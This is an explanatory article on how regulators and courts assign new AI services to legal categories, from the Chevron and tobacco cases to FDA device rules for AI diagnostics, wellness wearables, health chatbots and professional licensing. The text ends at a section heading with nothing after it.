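# Which Legal Category Do New AI Services Belong To? Disputes over AI Diagnostics, AI Trading Agents and AI Companions

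## What a legal category does and how a service is placed in one

Legal classification is the step in which a company, regulator or court decides which statutory definition a product or service falls under. Most regulation depends on this step because legislatures have mostly written rules for particular kinds of things, such as taxis, medical devices, investment advisers, bets and tobacco products, and each rule applies only to what meets its definition. New services often fit these definitions poorly. An AI system that reads photographs of moles, an AI agent that places stock trades in a customer's account and a chatbot that acts as a friend may each fit several definitions loosely or none exactly. A classification dispute occurs when companies, regulators or courts disagree about which definition applies.

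A legal category consists of a definition and the duties that apply to whatever meets it. These duties vary widely. In Barcelona, anyone who offers urban taxi rides needs a licence for each vehicle. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medicines and medical equipment, before selling it. An American investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their interests first. Bets are often subject to a special tax. Some categories amount to a ban because nothing in them could meet the conditions for sale. The category also determines whether a town hall, a health agency, a securities regulator or nobody supervises the service. Two companies with nearly the same service can therefore face very different costs, so a company may have good reason to spend years in court over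 its category.

### Three kinds of test

Legal definitions differ in what officials and judges have to examine. American food and drug law relies heavily on intended use, the purpose a maker has for a product. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* says that a "device" includes an instrument or machine "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". The physical object may matter very little. A magnifying lens sold as a hobbyist's tool for looking at stamps could be a medical device if the seller offered it for examining moles.

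Officials still have to work out what a maker intends. The FDA's regulation, *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Officials may infer it from what those people say, from the design or composition of the article, or from the circumstances of its distribution. According to the FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), the agency typically judges a new device from the company's own application, especially the draft labelling, and can draw on much wider evidence once the device is on sale. So intended use can be read narrowly, counting only the maker's claims, or broadly, counting design and known use too. The choice matters a great deal, and today's health chatbots raise it again.

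A functional test classifies a service by what it does, whatever its maker calls it. European Union law uses one for online business, defining an "information society service" as a service, normally a paid one, provided "at a distance, by electronic means and at the individual request of a recipient". A judge checks these features one by one and does not consider anyone's purpose. The difficulty is deciding how much of the business to look at. A ride-hailing app meets the definition only if the service is the app rather than the ride.

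Some legal definitions depend on form, or how a thing looks and how its seller presents it. In the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), the U.S. Congress extended the word "cigarette" to tobacco that sellers are likely to offer, or consumers to buy, as a cigarette "because of its appearance", its filler, its packet or its label. A product labelled as something else may therefore still be a cigarette. Under tests of economic substance, officials look instead at who pays whom, who carries the risk and what the return depends on. American tax law, for instance, disregards certain transactions that do not meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved. Substance matters most for financial products, because lawyers can write the same wager as several different kinds of contract.

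### Carve-outs and enforcement discretion

A service can meet a category's definition and still avoid its duties, for instance through a carve-out, a written exception that removes something from a category it would otherwise fall into. Some carve-outs are unconditional. Under the U.S. Code, a "cosmetic" is an article for cleansing or beautifying the body, except that the term "shall not include soap". Others have conditions, such as the rule that a dietary supplement is not a drug solely because its label makes a permitted health claim. The same section excludes certain software functions from the definition of "device", and much of the argument over AI diagnostics is about this exception.

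Companies usually lobby for exemptions from laws, but an exemption can also deprive them of a law's protection. The EU's Services Directive limits the licensing schemes that national governments may impose on businesses, but it excludes transport, so a firm classified as a transport service loses that protection.

The other route is enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated choice not to apply rules it could apply. In June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, issued a rule that required cigarette makers to disclose in every advertisement and on every pack that smoking is dangerous. The rule was due to take effect on 1 January 1965, but Congress asked for a delay, and the FTC used this discretion to postpone enforcement by six months. Congress passed its own labelling law in 1965.

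Both routes can let a company launch, but a carve-out in a statute protects it more securely than enforcement discretion does. A carve-out binds the regulator and the courts until the legislature repeals it. Enforcement discretion leaves the service inside the category, so the next head of the agency can start enforcing the law, and a private plaintiff or another authority can usually still argue that the law applied all along.

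### Who decides

A company is the first to classify its product, by describing what it sells. A US Senate committee report of 1935 observed that a manufacturer can determine whether an article counts as a food, a drug or both through the representations it makes in connection with a sale. For many products, the company's description settles the category because nobody with the power to challenge it objects. Where the law uses an intended-use test, the company's marketing is also evidence of that use, so a cautious firm will have lawyers review its advertisements before publishing them.

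If a regulator takes an interest, it can publish guidance on how it reads the definition, write a binding rule, reject or demand an application, or bring an enforcement case. A company that objects can go to court, and in many systems a competitor can too. Whatever regulators and courts decide, legislators can rewrite the definition if they have the votes.

In the United States, the weight that courts give a regulator's reading of a statute changed in 2024. For forty years they had followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about the definition of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat all the polluting equipment in one plant as a single source, as though it sat under a bubble, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the statute allowed this. Under the test it set out, a court first had to determine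 whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If so, the words of Congress prevailed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even when the judges would have read the words differently. When a definition was unclear, an agency could therefore defend the label it had chosen by showing that its reading was reasonable.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. The case concerned a National Marine Fisheries Service rule, but the reasoning applies to federal agencies generally. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". He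 reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, which judges must find for themselves.

The ruling leaves agencies some influence over classification. Judges may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was passed, has kept to it since, or based it on facts within its expertise. Congress can also authorize an agency to define a term, and courts will then check only that the agency stayed within that authority and reasoned properly. Older decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain in force.

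Critics and defenders of the ruling both appeal to predictability. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024) published the objection that the Court was taking over policy choices along with legal ones, and Andy Mergen warned there of "instability" for industries "that rely on clear signals from the regulators". The majority had argued that *Chevron* gave nobody anything to rely on, because it let agencies change course at will. For a company with a new service, both sides are partly right. A court's reading of the law should outlast a change of administration, which an agency's reading often did not. But a court rules only after someone sues, and until then the company can rely somewhat less than before on an agency's assurance about the service's legal category.

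### Cigarettes and Uber: how disputes end

The American fight over cigarettes involved all of these decision-makers. The LSU Law Center's *Reading a case closely* reproduces the main opinion and much of the dissent in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, with teaching notes, and together they cover most of the dispute.

The legal question was whether cigarettes were "drugs" or "devices", both of which were defined to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For most of the century, the FDA held that cigarettes were not drugs unless the sellers made health claims, so companies could keep them out of that category by not making any. From the 1920s, companies had advertised cigarettes as an aid to slimming, steady nerves and digestion, but they later stopped. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned the FDA to reconsider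 its position. The agency refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, saying that any expansion of the statute was a job for Congress.

The agency reversed itself with a rule that it proposed in August 1995 and issued in final form a year later, after receiving more than 700,000 comments. The FDA relied on the broad reading of intended use. Nicotine affects the body by sustaining addiction, stimulating and calming, and controlling weight. The FDA reasoned that manufacturers must have intended those effects because they were so widely known, because people smoked almost entirely to obtain them, and because the companies' own research and conduct showed that they designed cigarettes to deliver active doses. It concluded that nicotine was a drug and the cigarette a device for delivering it. It chose to apply its device powers, which were more flexible. It barred sales to anyone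 under 18, required shops to check photo identification for customers under 27, outlawed free samples, and limited most advertising to black text on white.

Tobacco manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. A trial court in North Carolina accepted that the FDA had jurisdiction but struck down the advertising limits. An appeals court rejected the whole scheme. On 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by five votes to four, as the O'Connor Institute's *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* records.

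Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned backwards from the duties to the definition. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, no device may stay on the market without reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and the FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. No directions on a packet could make smoking safe, so cigarettes would be unlawfully labelled devices. They would also belong in the highest risk class, where the FDA could not approve them. Classifying cigarettes as devices would therefore lead to a ban. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, while the FDA kept telling it that the agency had no authority over them. O'Connor concluded that cigarettes could not be devices under the Act, because that classification led to a result Congress had ruled out.

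The FDA had anticipated this problem and tried to avoid it through its reading of the word "safe". It argued that a ban would throw millions of addicts into withdrawal and create a black market in worse cigarettes, so leaving tobacco on sale was safer on balance. The majority answered that the Act requires officials to judge safety by weighing a device's benefit to the user against its risk, and that they may not compare regulatory policies instead. It added that Congress would hardly have delegated a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion".

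Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the majority had the order wrong. He argued that cigarettes fit the Act's literal words, that its purpose was to protect health, and that nothing in it forced the agency to ban every dangerous product. He pointed out that Congress had written "intended", not "claimed", and that the FDA already regulated sunscreens, fluoride and tanning lamps marketed without express claims. The companies objected that so loose a reading would turn air conditioners and thermal pyjamas into medical devices. Breyer conceded that the statute should not cover those, and proposed that a drug must act chemically within the body, as nicotine plainly does.

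The majority did not decide whether intention requires a claim. It assumed for the sake of argument that the FDA was right about this and ruled against the agency anyway. *Chevron* was in force at the time, but it required judges to defer to an agency only when the statute was unclear, and the majority found that Congress had spoken clearly.

Nine years later, Congress ended the dispute by creating a new category. The 2009 Act defines a "tobacco product" as one "made or derived from tobacco that is intended for human consumption". The definition excludes drugs and devices, so a nicotine product that its maker sells as a treatment stays under the medical rules. Other tobacco products moved into a separate chapter with its own standard. The FDA can now restrict sales or limit ingredients without finding cigarettes safe, if it finds the measure "appropriate for the protection of the public health".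 It must consider the effects on users and non-users, including whether smokers will quit and others will start. This is close to the balancing that the agency had tried to read into "safe" and the Court had rejected. Congress also stated that sales to adults would continue and that the Act should set no precedent for any other industry.

A new category also has boundaries. Congress named cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and let the FDA issue regulations to "deem" other tobacco products covered. The FDA used that power to add electronic cigarettes in May 2016, according to the advocacy site Counter Tobacco. *Loper Bright* leaves this sort of express grant in place.

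Uber's European case ended differently because the new service fit an existing category. A Barcelona taxi drivers' association sued in 2014, and the Spanish judge needed to know whether Uber was a transport service, which could require a licence, or an online intermediary, which probably would not. In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that an app that merely passes bookings between passengers and drivers would in principle be an information society service. But it found that Uber's non-professional drivers would not have been offering rides without the app, and that Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected the money, and could exclude drivers over their conduct. This "decisive influence" made the app an integral part of a transport service. Uber therefore lost the protection of EU rules on electronic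 commerce and on services, and each member state could regulate it.

The outcomes probably differed partly because each label would have brought different rules with it. European governments already had workable rules for carrying passengers, and could apply them to Uber or write new ones. As the majority read the FDA's device rules, the agency could not have regulated cigarettes without taking them off the market.

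## Medical device: AI diagnostics, wellness apps and health chatbots

The American definition of a medical device depends on intended use. The FDA and the cigarette companies fought over this test, and health software has reopened the argument. Section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent" and any "similar or related article", including parts and accessories. Such an article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. The FDA has long treated software as such an article. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes several kinds of software function, including patient records, administrative tools, programs that encourage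 a healthy lifestyle and some clinical decision support.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers in every class must register, list their products and report adverse events. Most AI devices fall in the middle class, where the maker usually has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, a process known as 510(k) clearance. High-risk devices need approval based on clinical evidence.

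By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, the first in 1995, and most serve radiology, cardiology or neurology. None appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market yet used it in a regulated way. So all the chatbots people consult about their health operate outside the device rules, and whether the rules should cover them depends on the legal definition of a device and its exceptions.

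### The exception for clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals recommendations about patients. The FDA explains when it falls outside the definition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind the agency or anyone else. The statute sets four conditions, all of which concern what the maker intends. A function is not a device if its maker:

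1. does not intend it to take in, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from other measuring equipment;
2. intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as published studies and clinical guidelines;
3. intends it to support or give recommendations "to a health care professional" about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition;
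4. intends that professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

A function must meet all of these conditions to qualify for the exception. Even then, Congress lets the health secretary order that the function be treated as a device, after notice and a comment period, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The conditions apply to each function separately, so one app can contain some functions that are devices and others that are not.

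Software that judges from a photograph whether a mole is malignant is a device because it analyses a medical image. The FDA treats any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if somebody took it for another reason, so a phone snapshot counts. A program that gives a doctor only a ranked list of possible diagnoses is still a device if it draws the list from an image.

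Under this condition, two programs that help with the same task can be regulated differently. A program that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary and suggested diagnosis for the radiologist to revise can avoid FDA review, but a program that analyzes the scan and writes the findings itself cannot. Similarly, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while a series of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. The FDA's distinction therefore depends on the type of data the software uses, which corresponds only roughly to the danger of a mistake.

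A tool that suggests treatments to doctors is more likely to avoid being classed as a device. It will normally meet the first three conditions if it works from the diagnosis and other facts in the patient's record, avoids images and signals, and offers a list of options. Its status then depends on how much of the supporting evidence the doctor can see. In one FDA example, software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies is not a device, because it supplies the full study reports, notes the strength of each, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. In another, software that ranks depression treatments by the same method is a device because it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the closest studies. The depression tool could presumably avoid device status by adding this information.

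Language models are harder to classify. The guidance allows developers to use AI if they describe the method, the data and the clinical validation results in plain language. The software should also point out details such as missing inputs for each patient. It is unclear whether a large model can give a doctor enough information to check its reasoning, and Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) also treats this as an open question.

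The exception also doesn't cover software for urgent decisions. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and it thinks a doctor with minutes to act has no time to review them. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device even when it uses only ordinary records.

A chatbot that reads a patient's own records and advises the patient does not qualify for the exception, because the third condition requires the recommendation to go to a health professional. The FDA defines that as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to give health care. Showing the patient the basis for its advice does not make the chatbot eligible. The exception relies on the reader's training as the safeguard. A doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can reject it, but most patients lack the training to check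 it. The same model could therefore be a device when a patient asks a question but exempt when a doctor asks the same question about the same records.

The FDA goes further in its guidance, saying that software functions that support or give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Strictly, that does not follow from the exception, because a product outside the exception must still meet the definition to be a device. A company can therefore argue that its chatbot gives information, not recommendations, or that it never intended anyone to use the chatbot for diagnosis.

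### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support and its 2019 guidance on wellness products without first consulting anyone outside the agency. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, announced the change at a consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes his reasoning about products that make no medical-grade claims: "let's let the market decide." The agency reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

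The 2022 version had drawn complaints from the start. Some lawyers thought the FDA had overstepped the Cures Act and was in effect regulating medical practice, and an industry group petitioned it to withdraw the document. Much of the criticism concerned software that gives a single, specific output, which the FDA had treated as a device function. It had treated risk scores for particular diseases the same way.

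Under the new guidance, software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements. The FDA's examples show that this exception is narrow. Software may predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it needs review if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours or adds genetic data of unproven relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that these examples do not make clear how far ahead software must predict to qualify.

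The FDA also slightly relaxed two other conditions. Whether doctors commonly discuss a piece of information is no longer decisive in itself, so long as accepted sources support the information's relevance to care. The agency also accepts less detailed explanations of how an algorithm works, which helps firms with complex or secret methods.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revised guidance changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) denies that it is a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Innolitics takes a similar view. Gonzalez and Newberger see a more expansive reading of the exception and ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since an unvalidated risk score can mislead a doctor. Covington's view is more convincing for image readers, emergency alarms and tools for patients, because the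 rules for them hardly changed. The change is large for risk scores that doctors use in planning care, because a maker that needed clearance in December 2025 might not need it a month later.

Gonzalez and Newberger also wonder why the FDA did not reinterpret the condition. Because the agency chose enforcement discretion instead, it can withdraw the concession later. Its leadership has already changed, and by August 2026 an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was speaking for the agency.

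### Wellness products and the Whoop dispute

FDA policy defines a general wellness product as one that its maker intends only for general wellness and that poses a low risk to users and others. The agency's device centre does not examine such products, even to determine whether they are devices. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) allows two kinds of claim. A maker may refer to general health without mentioning disease, for example by promising better sleep, fitness or relaxation. It may also link a healthy habit to a chronic condition if the link is well accepted and the wording is cautious enough. An app that tracks sleep and exercise can claim that doing so "may help living well with anxiety". An app that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy, even if it contains the same exercises.

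Wellness software has firmer protection than wellness hardware. The Cures Act itself excludes software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating disease. A wristband or lamp that relies on the policy may be protected only by the agency's choice not to enforce device rules.

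Whoop, a Boston company that makes fitness bands, tested the boundary between wellness products and medical devices with its Blood Pressure Insights feature, which it launched without asking the FDA for clearance. The feature estimates a wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, after a one-time calibration with an ordinary cuff. The FDA met with the company twice in May 2025, and on 14 July its *Warning Letter WHOOP, Inc* (2025) declared the feature an unauthorized device.

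The FDA argued that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so anyone who offers one intends a diagnostic use. It noted that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mention hypertension. It also relied on the feature's design, which placed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and on the company's marketing, which promised "medical-grade health & performance insights". The FDA thought Whoop's disclaimers were too weak to outweigh the design, and cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It also argued that the feature was not low-risk, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then go untreated and suffer a stroke or heart attack.

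Whoop replied that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the lifestyle exclusion covered it. The company kept selling the feature during the dispute.

*WHOOP, There It Is*, a January 2026 commentary by Karow, a consultant to device companies, criticizes both the FDA and Whoop. If every measurement that doctors use in diagnosis makes a product a device, then bathroom scales are devices, because weight is inherently associated with obesity, and the exclusion that Congress wrote means very little. Karow also considers misuse by some customers, with no figures on how many, a poor basis for classification. But Whoop had used the phrase "medical-grade" and sold the feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared. It was suggesting medical credibility to customers while denying a medical purpose to the FDA.

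In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA adopted most of Whoop's position. The agency may now treat a non-invasive sensor that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose as a wellness product if the maker intends the output solely for wellness. The maker must not offer the product as a substitute for an authorized device or let it prompt specific clinical action, and any values that mimic clinical ones must be validated. One of the agency's examples is a wrist-worn band that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. The policy does not cover a sensor that uses microneedles to read glucose, because it pierces the skin.

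Commentators disagreed about this text. Gonzalez and Newberger thought it left the warning letter with little force, while Innolitics believed the FDA had deliberately left Whoop out of it. The FDA settled the matter in mid-2026 with a short letter, reprinted in SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. The agency wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements against the feature "as modified", given the new guidance and the changes to the feature and its labelling. It did not concede that its 2025 analysis was wrong or that the feature is not a device.

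Within a year, the FDA went from calling blood pressure estimates too risky for the wellness policy to allowing them under it. The danger of a falsely reassuring reading had not changed, although the requirement to validate the numbers partly addresses it. A wellness product may now suggest that the user see a doctor when a reading is out of range, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a condition. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will learn that they should seek advice but not why. They do think the change is fairer to small companies. When those companies asked the FDA about such sensors, they used to hear that the sensors were devices, while large companies had sold similar features for years without review.

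### The argument over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that draws on health records the user uploads. The company offers it as a way to understand test results, clarify medical terms, prepare for appointments and explore wellness, and states that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, student authors at the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's health law centre, argues that this disclaimer fails. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

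By statute, a product comes under the FDA's authority if even one of its functions is for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. OpenAI therefore cannot rely on the parts of its service that discuss diet or sleep to avoid that authority.

Martin and Peile also argue that a company's own description does not settle the intended use. They cite the FDA's power to consider any relevant source of evidence, including how customers use the product. The current regulation in the eCFR does not contain the phrase "relevant source", but its examples of evidence include a firm's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it has not advertised. The FDA applied this reasoning to Whoop's disclaimers. Sidley, however, complained in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) that the agency had replaced a standard based mainly on claims with a broader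 and possibly "standardless" one.

The central issue is foreseeable use. Martin and Peile assume that people will ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid paying for a doctor. OpenAI knows that users of the ordinary chatbot routinely ask health questions. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI builds no barrier against such use, that omission is a deliberate design choice, so OpenAI intends the resulting diagnosis.

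This step depends on a broad reading of "intended". The Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022) argues that the agency must look beyond a company's awareness of how people use its product. The regulation has a proviso to that effect, but it covers only firms whose device the FDA has already authorized or exempted, and only uses by health care providers. ChatGPT Health has no authorization and its users are patients, so OpenAI could not claim the proviso. Even so, known use only "may" show intent under the regulation, so a foreseeable use may count as evidence without being enough alone. Martin and Peile also do not measure how often the product actually diagnoses anyone.

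OpenAI's defenders can also argue that the service gives information, as medical websites and reference books do. In a television interview that Karow quotes, Makary said that a device or software that is "simply providing information" needs no FDA regulation. Innolitics distinguishes a general-purpose chatbot from a product that a company markets for diagnosing or managing disease. A rule based on foreseeable use alone would also cover search engines, much as a loose reading of the tobacco definition would have covered thermal pyjamas.

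Martin and Peile answer that websites give everyone the same page, while ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's records and so presents them as medical knowledge applied to that person. This is a good reply. The information defence suits the ordinary chatbot better than a separate product with "Health" in its name that reads laboratory results. The reply also suggests a firmer basis than foreseeable misuse for calling the product a device, since OpenAI advertises the interpretation of test results and the FDA's stated view is that software giving recommendations to patients is a device. It is still unclear whether telling a patient what a result means counts as a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment, and an official would have to examine what the service produces to decide.

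Gary Weissman and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 the FDA's conditions for decision support that is not a device, then presented them with clinical scenarios, including emergencies. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) reports that both models still readily produced device-like recommendations. The models were first released in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely. The FDA has since softened its view of single recommendations, but it still treats urgent ones as device functions, so the emergency recommendations would probably still count as device functions today. The experiment weakens the idea that a company can keep a chatbot from being a medical device by instructing it not to act as one.

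Innolitics recommends that developers who want a credible wellness product build limits into the software, such as refusing questions about drug doses and diagnosis, and monitor what the chatbot says over time. Under the broad reading of intended use, these limits are also evidence in the company's favour.

### Chatbots for mental health

The FDA had discussed the same boundary two months before ChatGPT Health appeared. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to consider generative AI devices for mental health. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) describes how officials classified the products. An app that sends daily motivational tips is not a device. An app that teaches a daily skill to patients with diagnosed anxiety may be one, but the agency would not enforce its device rules because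 the risk is low. An app that provides therapy for a specific psychiatric disorder needs review before sale.

The committee discussed hypothetical prescription devices that use a language model to imitate a therapy session. Members wanted well-designed trials and, above all, assurance that a qualified human would step in during a crisis, such as a user talking about suicide. Officials asked how to design a control group for such a trial and how to keep a product safe when it continues to change after release.

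Officials' examples of what counts as a device all start from the purpose for which the maker offers the app. The research institute Data & Society argues in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that this is the wrong starting point. Its researchers studied how people use chatbots for emotional support and found that people regularly use general language models as mental health tools, whatever the developers call them. Users come to depend on these models in ways unlike their use of earlier digital health products. The institute adds that many developers deliberately describe their products as wellness, lifestyle or companionship tools to avoid the device rules.

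If the finding is right, classifying apps by their claims will cover those that openly offer therapy but miss many that people confide in. It is unclear how to fix this, because treating every chatbot that people use for comfort as a psychiatric device would cover most of the industry, including products not designed for medical use. Meanwhile, state legislatures have passed laws on therapy and on companion chatbots that do not rely on the device category.

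### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It contains 26 questions for the public, on topics including risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale and AI agents. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the discussion paper is neither final nor draft guidance.

Its main proposal is to rate each device on two scales, which Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls autonomy and clinical significance. These are roughly how independently the device acts and how much an error would matter. A tool that explains a term ahead of an appointment would rate low on both scales, and one that changes a patient's medication would rate high. Regulatory demands would increase with a device's ratings.

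The FDA is also considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluation before sale. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency was inspired by how the medical profession evaluates and credentials clinicians. A device would first undergo benchmark tests outside the clinic, and its performance would then be confirmed in real clinical use. The approach is appealing for chatbots because no maker can test every conversation in advance. After release, the maker might have to monitor both its own product and the underlying model, which another company may have built and may change.

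More than 500 comments had come in by the time RAPS's *GenAI* surveyed them, and their advice conflicts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, representing business, accepts the two scales as a way to decide how much evidence a device needs, but objects to using them as a new classification system because Congress has already set out how devices enter the three classes (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also worries that sharp steps between boxes on the grid would tempt makers to design around the boundaries. Provider groups want technology companies, not doctors, to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, because they say the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

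In the paper, the FDA observes that adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" does not make an output any less directive, and the Chamber agrees. But the Chamber also insists that the agency must first decide, function by function, whether software is a device at all, and only then apply the scales. The Chamber is right as a matter of law. The proposed framework would therefore govern a company that asks for authorization, but not a rival whose chatbot the FDA has never classified. RecovryAI, which makes a clinical application that talks to patients, is an example of a company that would be covered. In March 2026 the FDA gave the application breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed a device through review.

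### The European definition

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 also relies on the maker's purpose, but defines it by the maker's own label, instructions, promotional statements and clinical evaluation. Unlike the American regulation, it does not name known use by customers as evidence of that purpose. On the definition alone, a European company with a consistent disclaimer may therefore be in a stronger legal position than an American one, although regulators can still hold it to everything its advertising implies.

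Europe regulates software for doctors more strictly than the United States does. *Snitem v Premier ministre* (2017) arose from a trade association's challenge to a French rule that required certification of software that helps doctors prescribe. The Court of Justice held that a function that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it does not act in or on the human body. A function that only stores or transmits data is not a device, even if it is part of the same program. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction warnings for professionals as an example of software that is not a device, if the professional can review the basis for the warnings. The EU has no equivalent exception for software used by medical professionals.

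Rule 11 of the Regulation then sets the risk class. Software whose output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible damage. Software that monitors bodily processes is normally in class IIa too. Other software falls into class I, where the maker can usually certify its own product. An independent certifier, known as a notified body, must assess software in class IIa or above.

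Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require that outside assessment. Because Rule 11 puts most diagnostic software in class IIa or above, most AI diagnostics are high-risk and subject to further duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. As passed, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A health chatbot that its maker keeps outside the device definition does not become high-risk by this route.

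## Licensed profession: when the AI is treated as the doctor or the therapist

Device rules apply to a product, while professional licensing laws apply to whoever does a certain kind of work. In the United States each state writes its own licensing laws, and their definitions are broad. In Utah, practising medicine means diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human disease, injury, pain or other condition, physical or mental, by any means, or attempting to do so. Utah defines mental health therapy as the treatment or prevention of mental illness, which includes evaluating a person's condition, diagnosing it, setting a treatment plan and providing psychotherapy. Anyone who does this work without the right licence, or claims to be doing it, commits "unlawful conduct" under the state's code.

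A licence permits much more than a device authorization does. State boards license doctors who have passed examinations and completed supervised training. These doctors may then treat almost any condition, and they can lose the licence for misconduct. The FDA regulates devices and authorizes each one only for particular uses. Congress has barred the agency from interfering when a practitioner prescribes a lawfully marketed device for another condition.

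One AI can fall under both authorities. Suppose an app photographs a patient's face, concludes that the patient has acne and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. Under the FDA's interpretation, the app is a device because it analyses an image for a medical purpose. It also diagnoses and prescribes, which is the practice of medicine, so its maker needs permission from both authorities. Federal drug law adds another obstacle, because it allows pharmacists to dispense prescription-only drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe them.

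### How Utah waives its licensing law

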